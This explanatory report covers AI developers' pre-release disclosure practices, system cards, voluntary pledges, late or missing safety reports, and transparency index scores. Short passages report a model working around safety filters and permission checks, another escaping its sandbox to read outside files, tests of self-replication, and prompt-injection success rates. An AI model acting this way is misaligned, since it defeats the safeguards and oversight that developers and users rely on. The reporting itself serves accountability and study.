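# What AI developers disclose before releasing a model, and the role of transparency rules and whistleblowers

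## What AI developers disclose about a model, and when

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These companies also test the models for dangerous abilities and largely decide which results to publish and when, so everyone else depends on them for information. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard, test and deploy most advanced models. They know least about the systems that companies use only internally.

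Disputes over disclosure are often about timing, so it helps to know what happens to a model between the end of training and its release.

### From the end of training to general release

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a useful example because the company published several of the dates in its development. A developer first trains a model on enormous quantities of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, and then refines its behaviour with further training. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. Shortly after training began, OpenAI's engineers forecast the model's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, with high accuracy by extrapolating from far smaller models.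 At this point a developer's staff know that the model exists and roughly how capable it is, but the public usually knows neither.

Employees may start using a model while it is still being trained. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a model available for use within the developer's company, whether for a few weeks before a public release or for the model's whole life. Pistillo counts GPT-4 as available internally for six months. That figure comes from a passage in which OpenAI described six months of "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", which shows that staff had the model but not that they used it for the company's ordinary work.

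Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, gives examples of staff using the model, such as to translate the prompts for a safety test. People who use a model for real work learn things that formal tests can miss. While monitoring internal use of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found it working around safety filters and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Outsiders could read about this once Anthropic published that model's card on 1 September 2026.

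Outside testers get access to the model next, or at the same time. OpenAI began recruiting them for GPT-4 in August 2022, the month training ended, and eventually worked with more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and law. These experts attacked early versions of the model to find flaws, a practice called red teaming. The Alignment Research Center, a separate organisation, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and the conclusion was that it probably could not yet. So some outsiders knew a good deal about the model's dangers months before the public did. But OpenAI had picked them, and it acknowledged that its choice favoured people with ties to English-speaking Western countries and probably favoured the kinds of risk that academics and AI firms already focused on.

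After that, a developer may give a few customers access. OpenAI had "launch partners" for GPT-4 and learned from them how easily they could build applications on it. Companies often call this stage a "preview", but they use the same word for an experimental version that anyone may try, which is a public release, and for a version limited to a handful of vetted partners. Anthropic's June 2026 release combined wide and narrow access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners that defend critical software, with some of those safeguards lifted. The partners could find out for themselves what the less restricted model does, while other people had to rely on the system card.

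OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to developers on 14 March 2023, according to *GPT-4 Release*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Four days earlier, the company had run an internal round of adversarial tests on the launch version. OpenAI published the system card with the model, so users could test many of the card's claims themselves, but they could not learn how OpenAI had made the model just by using it. General release also creates a new information gap, because a developer can study use and misuse across all its customers, while each customer sees only their own use.

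### System cards and safety frameworks

The GPT-4 system card was modest by later standards. OpenAI examined twelve areas of risk, from invented facts to weapons proliferation, and compared an early version of the model that had few safeguards with the version at launch. It excluded image abilities and custom fine-tuning (further training for a special purpose), and warned that it had cherry-picked the printed examples to illustrate particular harms.

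Cards have since grown to book length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. It contains five kinds of information, which are worth distinguishing because a company may disclose a lot of one kind and almost none of another.

Information about abilities is the most familiar kind. Anthropic reported that the model had the strongest overall hacking skills of any it had released. Information about risks covers the harm a model's abilities may lead to. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. On safeguards, the company described filters that block dangerous requests and acknowledged that they would also block some harmless ones. The account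 of training takes up less than a page. It names broad types of data but does not give the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Anthropic also disclosed an incident from outside testing, in which a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

Anthropic ran most of the tests in that card in-house. Outside evaluators contributed to its risk judgements and to the decision to launch, but a system card is mainly a company's account of its own product.

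A safety framework sets out, for all of a developer's models, which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what safeguards each level of ability requires. Under OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a high-level goal. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at that level, which meant stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

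A reader needs the card to tell whether anybody ran the tests described in the framework, and needs the framework to tell whether an alarming result should have changed the developer's plans. Frameworks are now common. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

### Four acts that are easy to confuse

*Late release* means a developer has a model but does not yet let the public use it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in 2026 while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. It explained the delay publicly, then released the model on 3 September. During the delay, nobody outside the company was using a product whose dangers they had not heard about, but a late release also extends the period when only insiders have the model.

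*Late reporting* means that the first public report on an event, such as a public release or an incident, comes some time after it. The disclosure lag is the number of days between the two. If a company releases a model on the first of the month and publishes its system card on the 22nd, the lag is 21 days, however thorough the card is. For Astra the lag was zero, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) pointed readers to the full system card on launch day. The lag also depends on which event the count starts from. Counted from the end of training, GPT-4's lag would be about seven months, but calling that late assumes a duty to report on unreleased models, which OpenAI's pledge to the White House later in 2023 did not include.

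*Incomplete reporting* leaves something out. The standard example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI stated that it was leaving these out, so readers knew what was missing and could argue about it. An omission that a company does not mention is much harder to notice. Selective disclosure is the narrower charge that a company's omissions depend on what the information shows, for instance that it reports good results and leaves out bad ones. Establishing such a pattern takes more than one omission.

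*False reporting* requires an untrue statement, but an untrue statement may be an honest mistake. Anthropic's June 2026 card rated the model's alignment risk (the risk of harm from a model acting against human intentions) as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days after publication and recorded the change in a dated list at the front of the card. The error had made the model look riskier than Anthropic believed it was, so there is little reason to think it was deliberate. When an error makes the company look better, showing that it was deliberate takes further evidence about what the company knew at the time. The list also shows that Anthropic changed one of the model's safeguards within two days of publication and rewrote the card to match, which is a reason to keep dated copies.

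### Why developers hold back, and why outsiders want to know early

The best-known early case of a developer withholding a model for fear of misuse is GPT-2. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but declined to release it in full. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible abuses such as misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but kept back the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. That May it described its plan as "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time so that people could study each before the next came out. It released the full model nine months after the announcement.

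It is unclear whether the delay helped. When it ended, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, which may mean that the delay worked or that the danger was small to begin with. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had meanwhile shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to generate propaganda. *How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts that two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, replicated the model that August, although critics had complained that nobody could replicate the results without the code and training details. OpenAI knew of five other groups that had done the same. It had expected some replication and hoped mainly to allow time for discussion. Although OpenAI delayed the release, it told the public from the first day what GPT-2 could do and what it was withholding.

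By 2023 OpenAI was also citing competition as a reason for withholding details. It attributed the omissions in the GPT-4 report to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It gave both reasons for the whole list of omissions, so readers cannot tell which reason applied to which detail.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, and asked whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research. Preserving a competitive advantage came up as a reason to keep such models internal in 12 interviews, a shortage of computing power in 10, and security in 6, including the worry that rivals could copy a model by training on its outputs. The need for revenue came up as a reason to release them in 10. These answers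 are predictions from the minority of the 182 people invited who agreed to talk. They show which motives researchers find plausible, but not what any company has decided.

Apart from preventing misuse, one safety argument for disclosing less is that it may slow racing between developers. OpenAI worried that GPT-4 would set off a race in which safety standards fell, and hired forecasters to estimate how the launch might affect it. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months or publicizing it more quietly would reduce the acceleration. A developer concerned about racing therefore has some reason to keep a new ability private, which conflicts with the safety case for early disclosure.

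Of the reasons developers give for withholding information about a model, unfinished testing is the easiest to accept, because partial results can mislead. It is also the easiest to check. It stops applying when the tests end, while developers can cite competition indefinitely.

Users need to know where a model fails before they rely on it. Bengio and colleagues note that limited disclosure makes models harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study, even where some limits are necessary to protect trade secrets. The case for disclosure is strongest in the months before release, because some risks arise while a model is still used only inside the company. OpenAI wrote of Astra that the risk of the model taking unauthorised actions applied to internal development as well as external deployment. One of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed called internal-only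 deployment "a big risk factor, because there's just less information". Almost all of the 25 favoured measures based on transparency, though they disagreed over whether governments should set firm limits on what companies may build.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Companies first made broad promises about disclosure to governments. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the sixth commitment of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the company's safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, a discussion of societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

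The wording gives companies considerable discretion. The reporting duty covers only public releases, so a model kept inside the company needs no report. Commitment six sets no deadline, although the preamble mentions testing products before release and publishing the results. Companies have to include evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and they judge that for themselves. The commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier, but it is unclear whether the frontier changes over time. If it means the models of July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every leading model since then. If it moves with the industry, a company doesn't have to report on a new model that is less powerful than a rival's. Fortune (2023) pointed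 out on the day of the announcement that the commitments also lacked detail on who would hold the companies accountable.

Sixteen companies from several countries, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is mostly about safety frameworks. Each company promised to publish one before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and what the company would do if a risk reached them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

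Signatories also agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of these promises, except where the information would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the ...". The White House text has no commercial exception for reports on models, so the later pledge is looser on this point. It is firmer about information that companies cannot publish, which they should still share with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The signatories also reaffirmed public reporting on models' capabilities and limitations, but only as one item in a list of current best practices, without the 2023 detail on what a report should contain.

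Both sets of pledges are transparency norms, meaning that companies are expected to keep their promises but face no legal penalty for breaking them. Outside groups have since scored companies on how well they keep the pledges, and California and the European Union have passed laws requiring disclosure.

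## Models released without a system card

In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each released a leading model before publishing its system card. OpenAI also released several models for which it never published a separate card. The table measures each delay from launch day, even where the company called the launch limited or a preview. It includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for comparison.

| Model | Launch | First system card | Lag | Developer's explanation |
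|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Limited release |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 23 days | Preview, with a fuller report to follow |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | None given |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | None of its own | – | Same underlying model as one already tested |
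| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | – | Same underlying model as one already tested |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 days | – |

### Limited releases and previews

Deep research is a tool in ChatGPT that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a long report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced it on 2 February for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, who pay $200 a month. It ran on a version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. Deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions. This was twice the score of the next best model OpenAI listed, though deep research had the advantage of browsing the web and running code.

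OpenAI published no safety results when it launched Deep Research. Zvi Mowshowitz asked the company about this and printed its reply in *We're in Deep Research* (2025), an issue of his AI newsletter. OpenAI said that it had tested the version of o3 behind the tool and rated it "Medium" risk, and that it would publish a system card when it gave access to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. Mowshowitz inferred that, as a general rule, OpenAI considered itself obliged to report on a model released to Plus users, free users or software developers, but not on one released only to Pro users.

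OpenAI kept to the rule, publishing the card on 25 February, the same day that Plus users got the tool, as the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company did its main safety testing before the Pro launch, then did more human probing and automated tests in the weeks before the wider release. Pro users were also limited to 100 reports a month, which reduced the harm anyone could do with the tool while OpenAI monitored its use.

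The $200 monthly fee was not much of a barrier. Mowshowitz pointed out that anyone could pay it, and that someone who wanted more reports could open several accounts. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed that releasing a model in stages was valuable, but replied that this "doesn't mean 'anything goes as long as it's 200/month'". OpenAI's rules at the time barred it from deploying a model rated above "Medium", and for 23 days the public had only the company's word that this model deserved that rating.

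Some of the information in the eventual card would have been useful to the first customers. One outside tester had used deep research to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI also measured how often instructions planted in material the tool reads could change its answers. The most successful attack worked in 18.5% of trials before OpenAI added protections and in 2.6% afterwards, though the samples were small. A limited launch may justify publishing only a short card at first, with the rating and the main results, but it is a poor reason to publish nothing when the company already has the results.

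Google gave a similar but vaguer explanation for the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It launched the model on 25 March 2025 as its most capable yet. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote on 9 April that Google had still not published a card, apparently breaking pledges it had made at the White House and in Seoul. A Google spokesperson had told them a week earlier that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model, although Google had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

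The card that appeared on 17 April was six pages long. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Google rejected as "inaccurate" any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments. Google promised a more detailed technical report once the final version was fully available, and planned a more complete safety report only "once per model family". It called the current version a preview, although people could use it through Google's AI Studio and the company had announced it was making the model widely available to American college students.

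Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". It lacked important results, such as those of attempts to get bioweapon instructions out of the model. Bankston thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until full release. The first would mean that Google had released a model without knowing how dangerous it was, while the second would mean that it was reporting its results late. Google said it had tested the model before release, which counts against the first explanation, but its statement was very general, and someone reading the six pages could not tell which was true.

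Developers have some reason to wait until a preview ends before publishing a full report, since the model can change before the final version and a long report on a version that will soon disappear takes staff away from other work. But how much harm people can do with a model depends on its abilities and on who has access to it, and neither changes when the company removes the word "preview". A rule that ties the full report to the end of the preview also has no deadline, because a developer can leave a popular model in preview for as long as it likes. The White House pledge covered "public releases" and made no exception for previews.

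### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, a family of models aimed mainly at programmers, on 14 April 2025. Some outsiders had already been using it for two weeks without knowing what it was. Willison writes that OpenAI had offered it under the codename Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. The day after the launch, TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted a spokesperson as saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would have no separate system card.

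OpenAI's rationale, according to Kahn and Nolan, was that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. The principle is sensible. If a company has tested a more capable model and found it safe enough to release, a weaker one is unlikely to add much danger from its capabilities, such as help with building a weapon. Testing also takes time and skilled people, so it makes sense to focus on the most capable models.

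The principle works best when the stronger model and its test results are already public. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, with a safety report, on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1. For those two days, customers could not look up the tests on the models that supposedly made GPT-4.1 unremarkable. The gap was short, but it shows that OpenAI was measuring the frontier partly by models that only its own staff could fully assess.

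OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with one model to promote it and with another to explain why it needed no system card. The launch post presented it as a large improvement over an older model, GPT-4o, and reported that paid graders preferred the websites GPT-4.1 built 80% of the time. To explain the missing card, OpenAI compared it with o3, next to which it was ordinary. Both comparisons were accurate. However, OpenAI's published safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, which the company judged to be below the level that would rule out release. Kahn and Nolan observed that nobody outside the company could tell whether the better model had exceeded that level.

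A less capable model can still be less safe if it follows harmful instructions more readily or is more prone to deceive its users. According to Wikipedia's article *GPT-4.1*, two teams independently found evidence that GPT-4.1 might be more misaligned than GPT-4o. One was led by the Oxford researcher Owain Evans, and the other was at SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their flaws. Their findings don't show that the model was dangerous, but they suggest that comparing it with o3 on benchmarks could not have settled whether it was safe, and that OpenAI's customers had to learn about a possible weakness from others.

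A month later, OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers, as Zeff (2025) reported in *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. According to TechCrunch, the company's head of safety systems now gave a fuller defence, saying that the safety considerations for GPT-4.1 were substantial but different from those for frontier models. OpenAI also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a website for its internal test results, and promised to publish such results more often. This was a reasonable partial remedy, but if the safety considerations were substantial, OpenAI should have published a few pages on them at launch.

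In the week it launched GPT-4.1, OpenAI revised its safety framework to no longer require safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided. Some liked the new version's clearer risk categories, while Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Bankston had a similar concern about Google's plan to publish one full report per model family, because a version tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model. Both policies rely on tests of one model to cover related models. Whether they do is partly an empirical question, and only the developer has the data to answer it.

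### Grok 4

xAI presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 in an hour-long demonstration, at which Musk declared it to be "better than Ph.D. level". Axios, in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), pointed out that nobody on stage mentioned what had happened the day before, when the Grok chatbot had produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison was among the first to complain that the new model had no card.

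Unlike OpenAI and Google, xAI offered no explanation. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a card existed or was coming, and the company did not respond. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, wrote on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Although he works for a competitor, he raised fair questions about which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for extra safeguards.

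xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, answers the last of these, and the answer is yes. On the text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories, the web version of Grok 4 scored 71%. Human experts score 22.1%. It also beat experts at finding mistakes in biological protocols, by 44% to 38.4%. xAI named expert-level biology as the "area of highest concern" and explained that it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons because of the model's abilities. It judged the overall risk of malicious use to be low, and noted that a high score on these tests shows knowledge and does not necessarily mean more danger.

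So xAI held back fairly important information for up to 42 days. (The card is dated by its last update, so it may have first appeared earlier.) xAI also did not say when it added the filters, and its test results describe the versions "now available" to customers, meaning those of August. Readers therefore cannot tell from the card how well the filters protected the public when the model launched on 9 July, or whether they were in place at all. A card published that day would have recorded the safeguards as they then stood.

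### The dispute over OpenAI's Pro models

OpenAI often sells its best models in two forms, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking and the slower, far more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI describes Pro as the same underlying model with parallel test-time compute, which roughly means that the system tries several lines of reasoning at once and uses the results to give a better answer.

In a forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means "state of the art"), Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) describe how they noticed the gap in reporting on these models. They had accidentally run a set of biology research questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost them $6,000. On questions about reading scientific figures, Pro scored 78.3% without tools, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. The researchers looked for OpenAI's own safety results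 for Pro to check this against and found none.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025. The first model that seemed to the two researchers to outclass it was Opus 4.6, released 56 days later, on 5 February 2026. Their "median guess" was therefore that, for about two months, the world's best model for at least some biology tasks with dangerous uses was on sale without any published safety tests. The evidence was indirect, since a model's score for reading figures is weak evidence of whether it could help someone make weapons. Better evidence would have been hard to get without the missing test results.

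On 5 March 2026 OpenAI again released a model without a system card, GPT-5.4 Pro. It scored 58.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, against 53.1% for Opus 4.6 and 51.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published the same day, does not mention Pro. Mahajan and his co-author did not believe that GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI's filters against dangerous requests also applied to it. They complained that researchers who follow AI risk by reading system cards would underestimate what the best available system could do.

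After other forum users replied, the two added a prominent correction acknowledging that Pro models had gone without cards since at least o3-pro in 2025, and that other people had noticed. More importantly, they wrote, Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra machinery around it. One of them conceded that "leading system" would have been more accurate than "leading model". This weakens the original charge a good deal, because OpenAI had tested the model inside GPT-5.4 Pro and published the results. But it had not published evidence of how much more the model could do with the extra computing power. The two stood by their main recommendation that a small independent team run standard safety tests on every major model released without a substantial card.

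OpenAI had set out its position on Pro models before. When it released o3-pro, it referred readers to the o3 card. In the GPT-5 card, it called the ordinary model's results "strong proxies" for Pro's, but it tested Pro separately on biology because the ordinary model was already close to the "High" risk level and the extra computing power might raise Pro's scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro came out, states in its introduction that the company generally relies on the ordinary model's results, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting "could materially impact" the risks or the safeguards needed.

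This explanation is more substantive than calling a model a "preview" or "not a frontier model". The two versions share the same weights, so there is good reason to expect them to refuse much the same requests. As one forum user pointed out, anybody with access to the ordinary model can get part of Pro's added capability by asking the same question many times and having a model pick the best answer. In his review of that card, *GPT 5.5* (2026), Mowshowitz thought that relying on the ordinary model's results was fine in most cases. He had criticized OpenAI much more harshly over deep research.

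The GPT-5.5 card also shows where the approach falls short. OpenAI tested its models on the practical know-how involved in creating a biological threat, which people usually learn only by doing the work. GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%, a result that OpenAI mentioned in the text but left out of the chart. On a biochemistry test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. The Pro setting added nearly seven points, about five times the 1.35-point gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5.

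Neither result changed any decision. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology, with the safeguards that level requires, and Pro's gain in biochemistry was far short of the 30-point jump the company had set as its trigger for further investigation. But the figures show that the ordinary model's scores can indicate fairly well which safeguards Pro needs while being a bad guide to the most that OpenAI's customers can get out of Pro. This difference matters most for a model just under a threshold, as GPT-5 was.

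OpenAI is also somewhat inconsistent about what it calls a model. It offered software developers GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro as two new models with separate prices (Willison, 2026), but it treats Pro as a setting for safety reporting. Brundage had objected to this when o3-pro came out. He argued that the term "system card" is used because the model isn't the only thing that matters, and that OpenAI should say so if it had decided a full assessment wasn't worth the time. The GPT-5.5 card largely meets that objection, although OpenAI still decides for itself when the difference is large enough to test.

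### Practice in late 2026

OpenAI now usually publishes a system card on the day it launches a major model. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in its AI incidents and hazards database, notes that the company at first gave Astra only to selected organisations. In February 2025, OpenAI had treated limited access as a reason to delay a system card, but it published Astra's while access was still limited. It also published a safety overview that included internal results. One was that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, an earlier model.

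OpenAI now reports on much smaller releases too. By late November 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed addenda for updates to existing models, a card for an image generator and another for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The classifier is much further from the frontier than GPT-4.1 was. A California law has required transparency reports from developers of frontier models since January 2026, so the change is not purely voluntary.

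xAI has also moved away from its practice of summer 2025. It dated its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) 17 November and its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) 7 April, and it has since published cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. These dates alone do not establish the lags, which depend on when customers first got each model, but xAI no longer leaves people guessing whether a card exists.

Its newer cards, however, have a different emphasis. *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, describes its "primary purpose" as detailing the model's capabilities so that people know where it is most useful. The first dozen or so pages are mostly about coding, office work and search. Results on hacking and biology follow, including a score of 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and xAI describes the model's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold". Next to the score, it does not state the threshold or the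 experts' score of 22.1%, which it had included in the Grok 4 card. A reader who sees only the newer card would not guess that xAI had called a similar score superhuman in 2025. That earlier result covered only text questions, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

The evidence is too patchy to say that publishing a system card on release day is standard practice across the industry. Mahajan and his co-author wrote in March 2026 that many other developers, including makers of open models, published far too little for anyone to assess the risks. They thought independent testing would be especially useful for Chinese open models, and had worked on a safety evaluation of one, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Outsiders can test such a model without the company's help because anyone can download it, but they can only start after its release, when the company can no longer take it back.

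## Scoring companies on what they publish

Several research groups compare companies by scoring their disclosures. They write a list of yes-or-no questions, search each company's public documents for the answers and add up the points. Two such studies rank the same companies very differently, even though they share some researchers and much of their method. One covers transparency in general and the other the White House pledges of 2023.

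### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many uses. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored the companies that build these models on 100 questions, which they call indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, divides the indicators into three groups. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 cover what happens after release, from usage statistics to policies on whistleblowers.

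A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. One indicator is whether the company reveals how much clean water it used in training. Another is whether it tests a model's risks before release and publishes the results when the model comes out.

The team contacted 23 companies in April 2025. Seven (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) agreed to report on every indicator for their main model. For six others that seemed too important to leave out (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the team wrote the reports itself from public documents. It also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found information that the people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the people had found on eight.

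Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and had a week to give a first response, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.7 points.

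The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. No other company reached 50, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their model's abilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results on time. Wan and colleagues point out that good results on abilities help sell a model, while results on risks may be used in lawsuits against the company.

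The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, as does Amazon, which scored 39. These four averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A plausible explanation is that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it wants to know about the training data and safety tests, which most consumers could do little with. But four firms are not many to generalize from. IBM may also have had fewer secrets worth protecting, since it put the cost of its model at about $10 million, a modest sum in this industry.

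Five of the companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of frontier AI, and they finished in the middle, between Meta's 31 and Anthropic's 46. The researchers knew of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggested that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one. Companies with similar scores can still disclose different things. Google and Amazon finished two points apart, but on 18 indicators one of them disclosed enough and the other did not.

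### Did companies become less open?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The university's institute for human-centred AI announced the latest result under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The averages alone aren't enough to show a decline, because the team changed both the list of companies and most of the questions between 2024 and 2025.

About two-thirds of the fall comes from changes in which companies were scored. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their published scores imply that their average fell by only five or six points, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average by more than eight points. The rest of the fall came from losing the companies that dropped out after 2024, which had scored somewhat above average.

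Scores also depend on who prepared the report. In 2025, companies that wrote their own averaged 54, while those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. Part of this gap is probably a real difference in openness, since the first group also did better on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log. But companies that write their own reports can also reveal information that researchers couldn't find by searching. Excluding Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, the average for companies scored in both years fell by less than two points.

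Some companies' scores changed much more than that. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14. All five members of the Frontier Model Forum lost points, though Amazon lost only two.

These drops in score are hard to interpret because the indicators changed. Of the 100 indicators used in 2025, 55 were new, only nine were unchanged, and the team had deliberately made some of the others stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do. In 2025, it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for in the later stages of development. Unless someone scores the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators, it is impossible to tell how much of a company's drop comes from stricter criteria.

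The best evidence of a decline is therefore the specific facts that companies stopped publishing. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4. Some leading companies, most clearly Meta, did become less open, but the 17-point drop greatly exaggerates the change across the industry.

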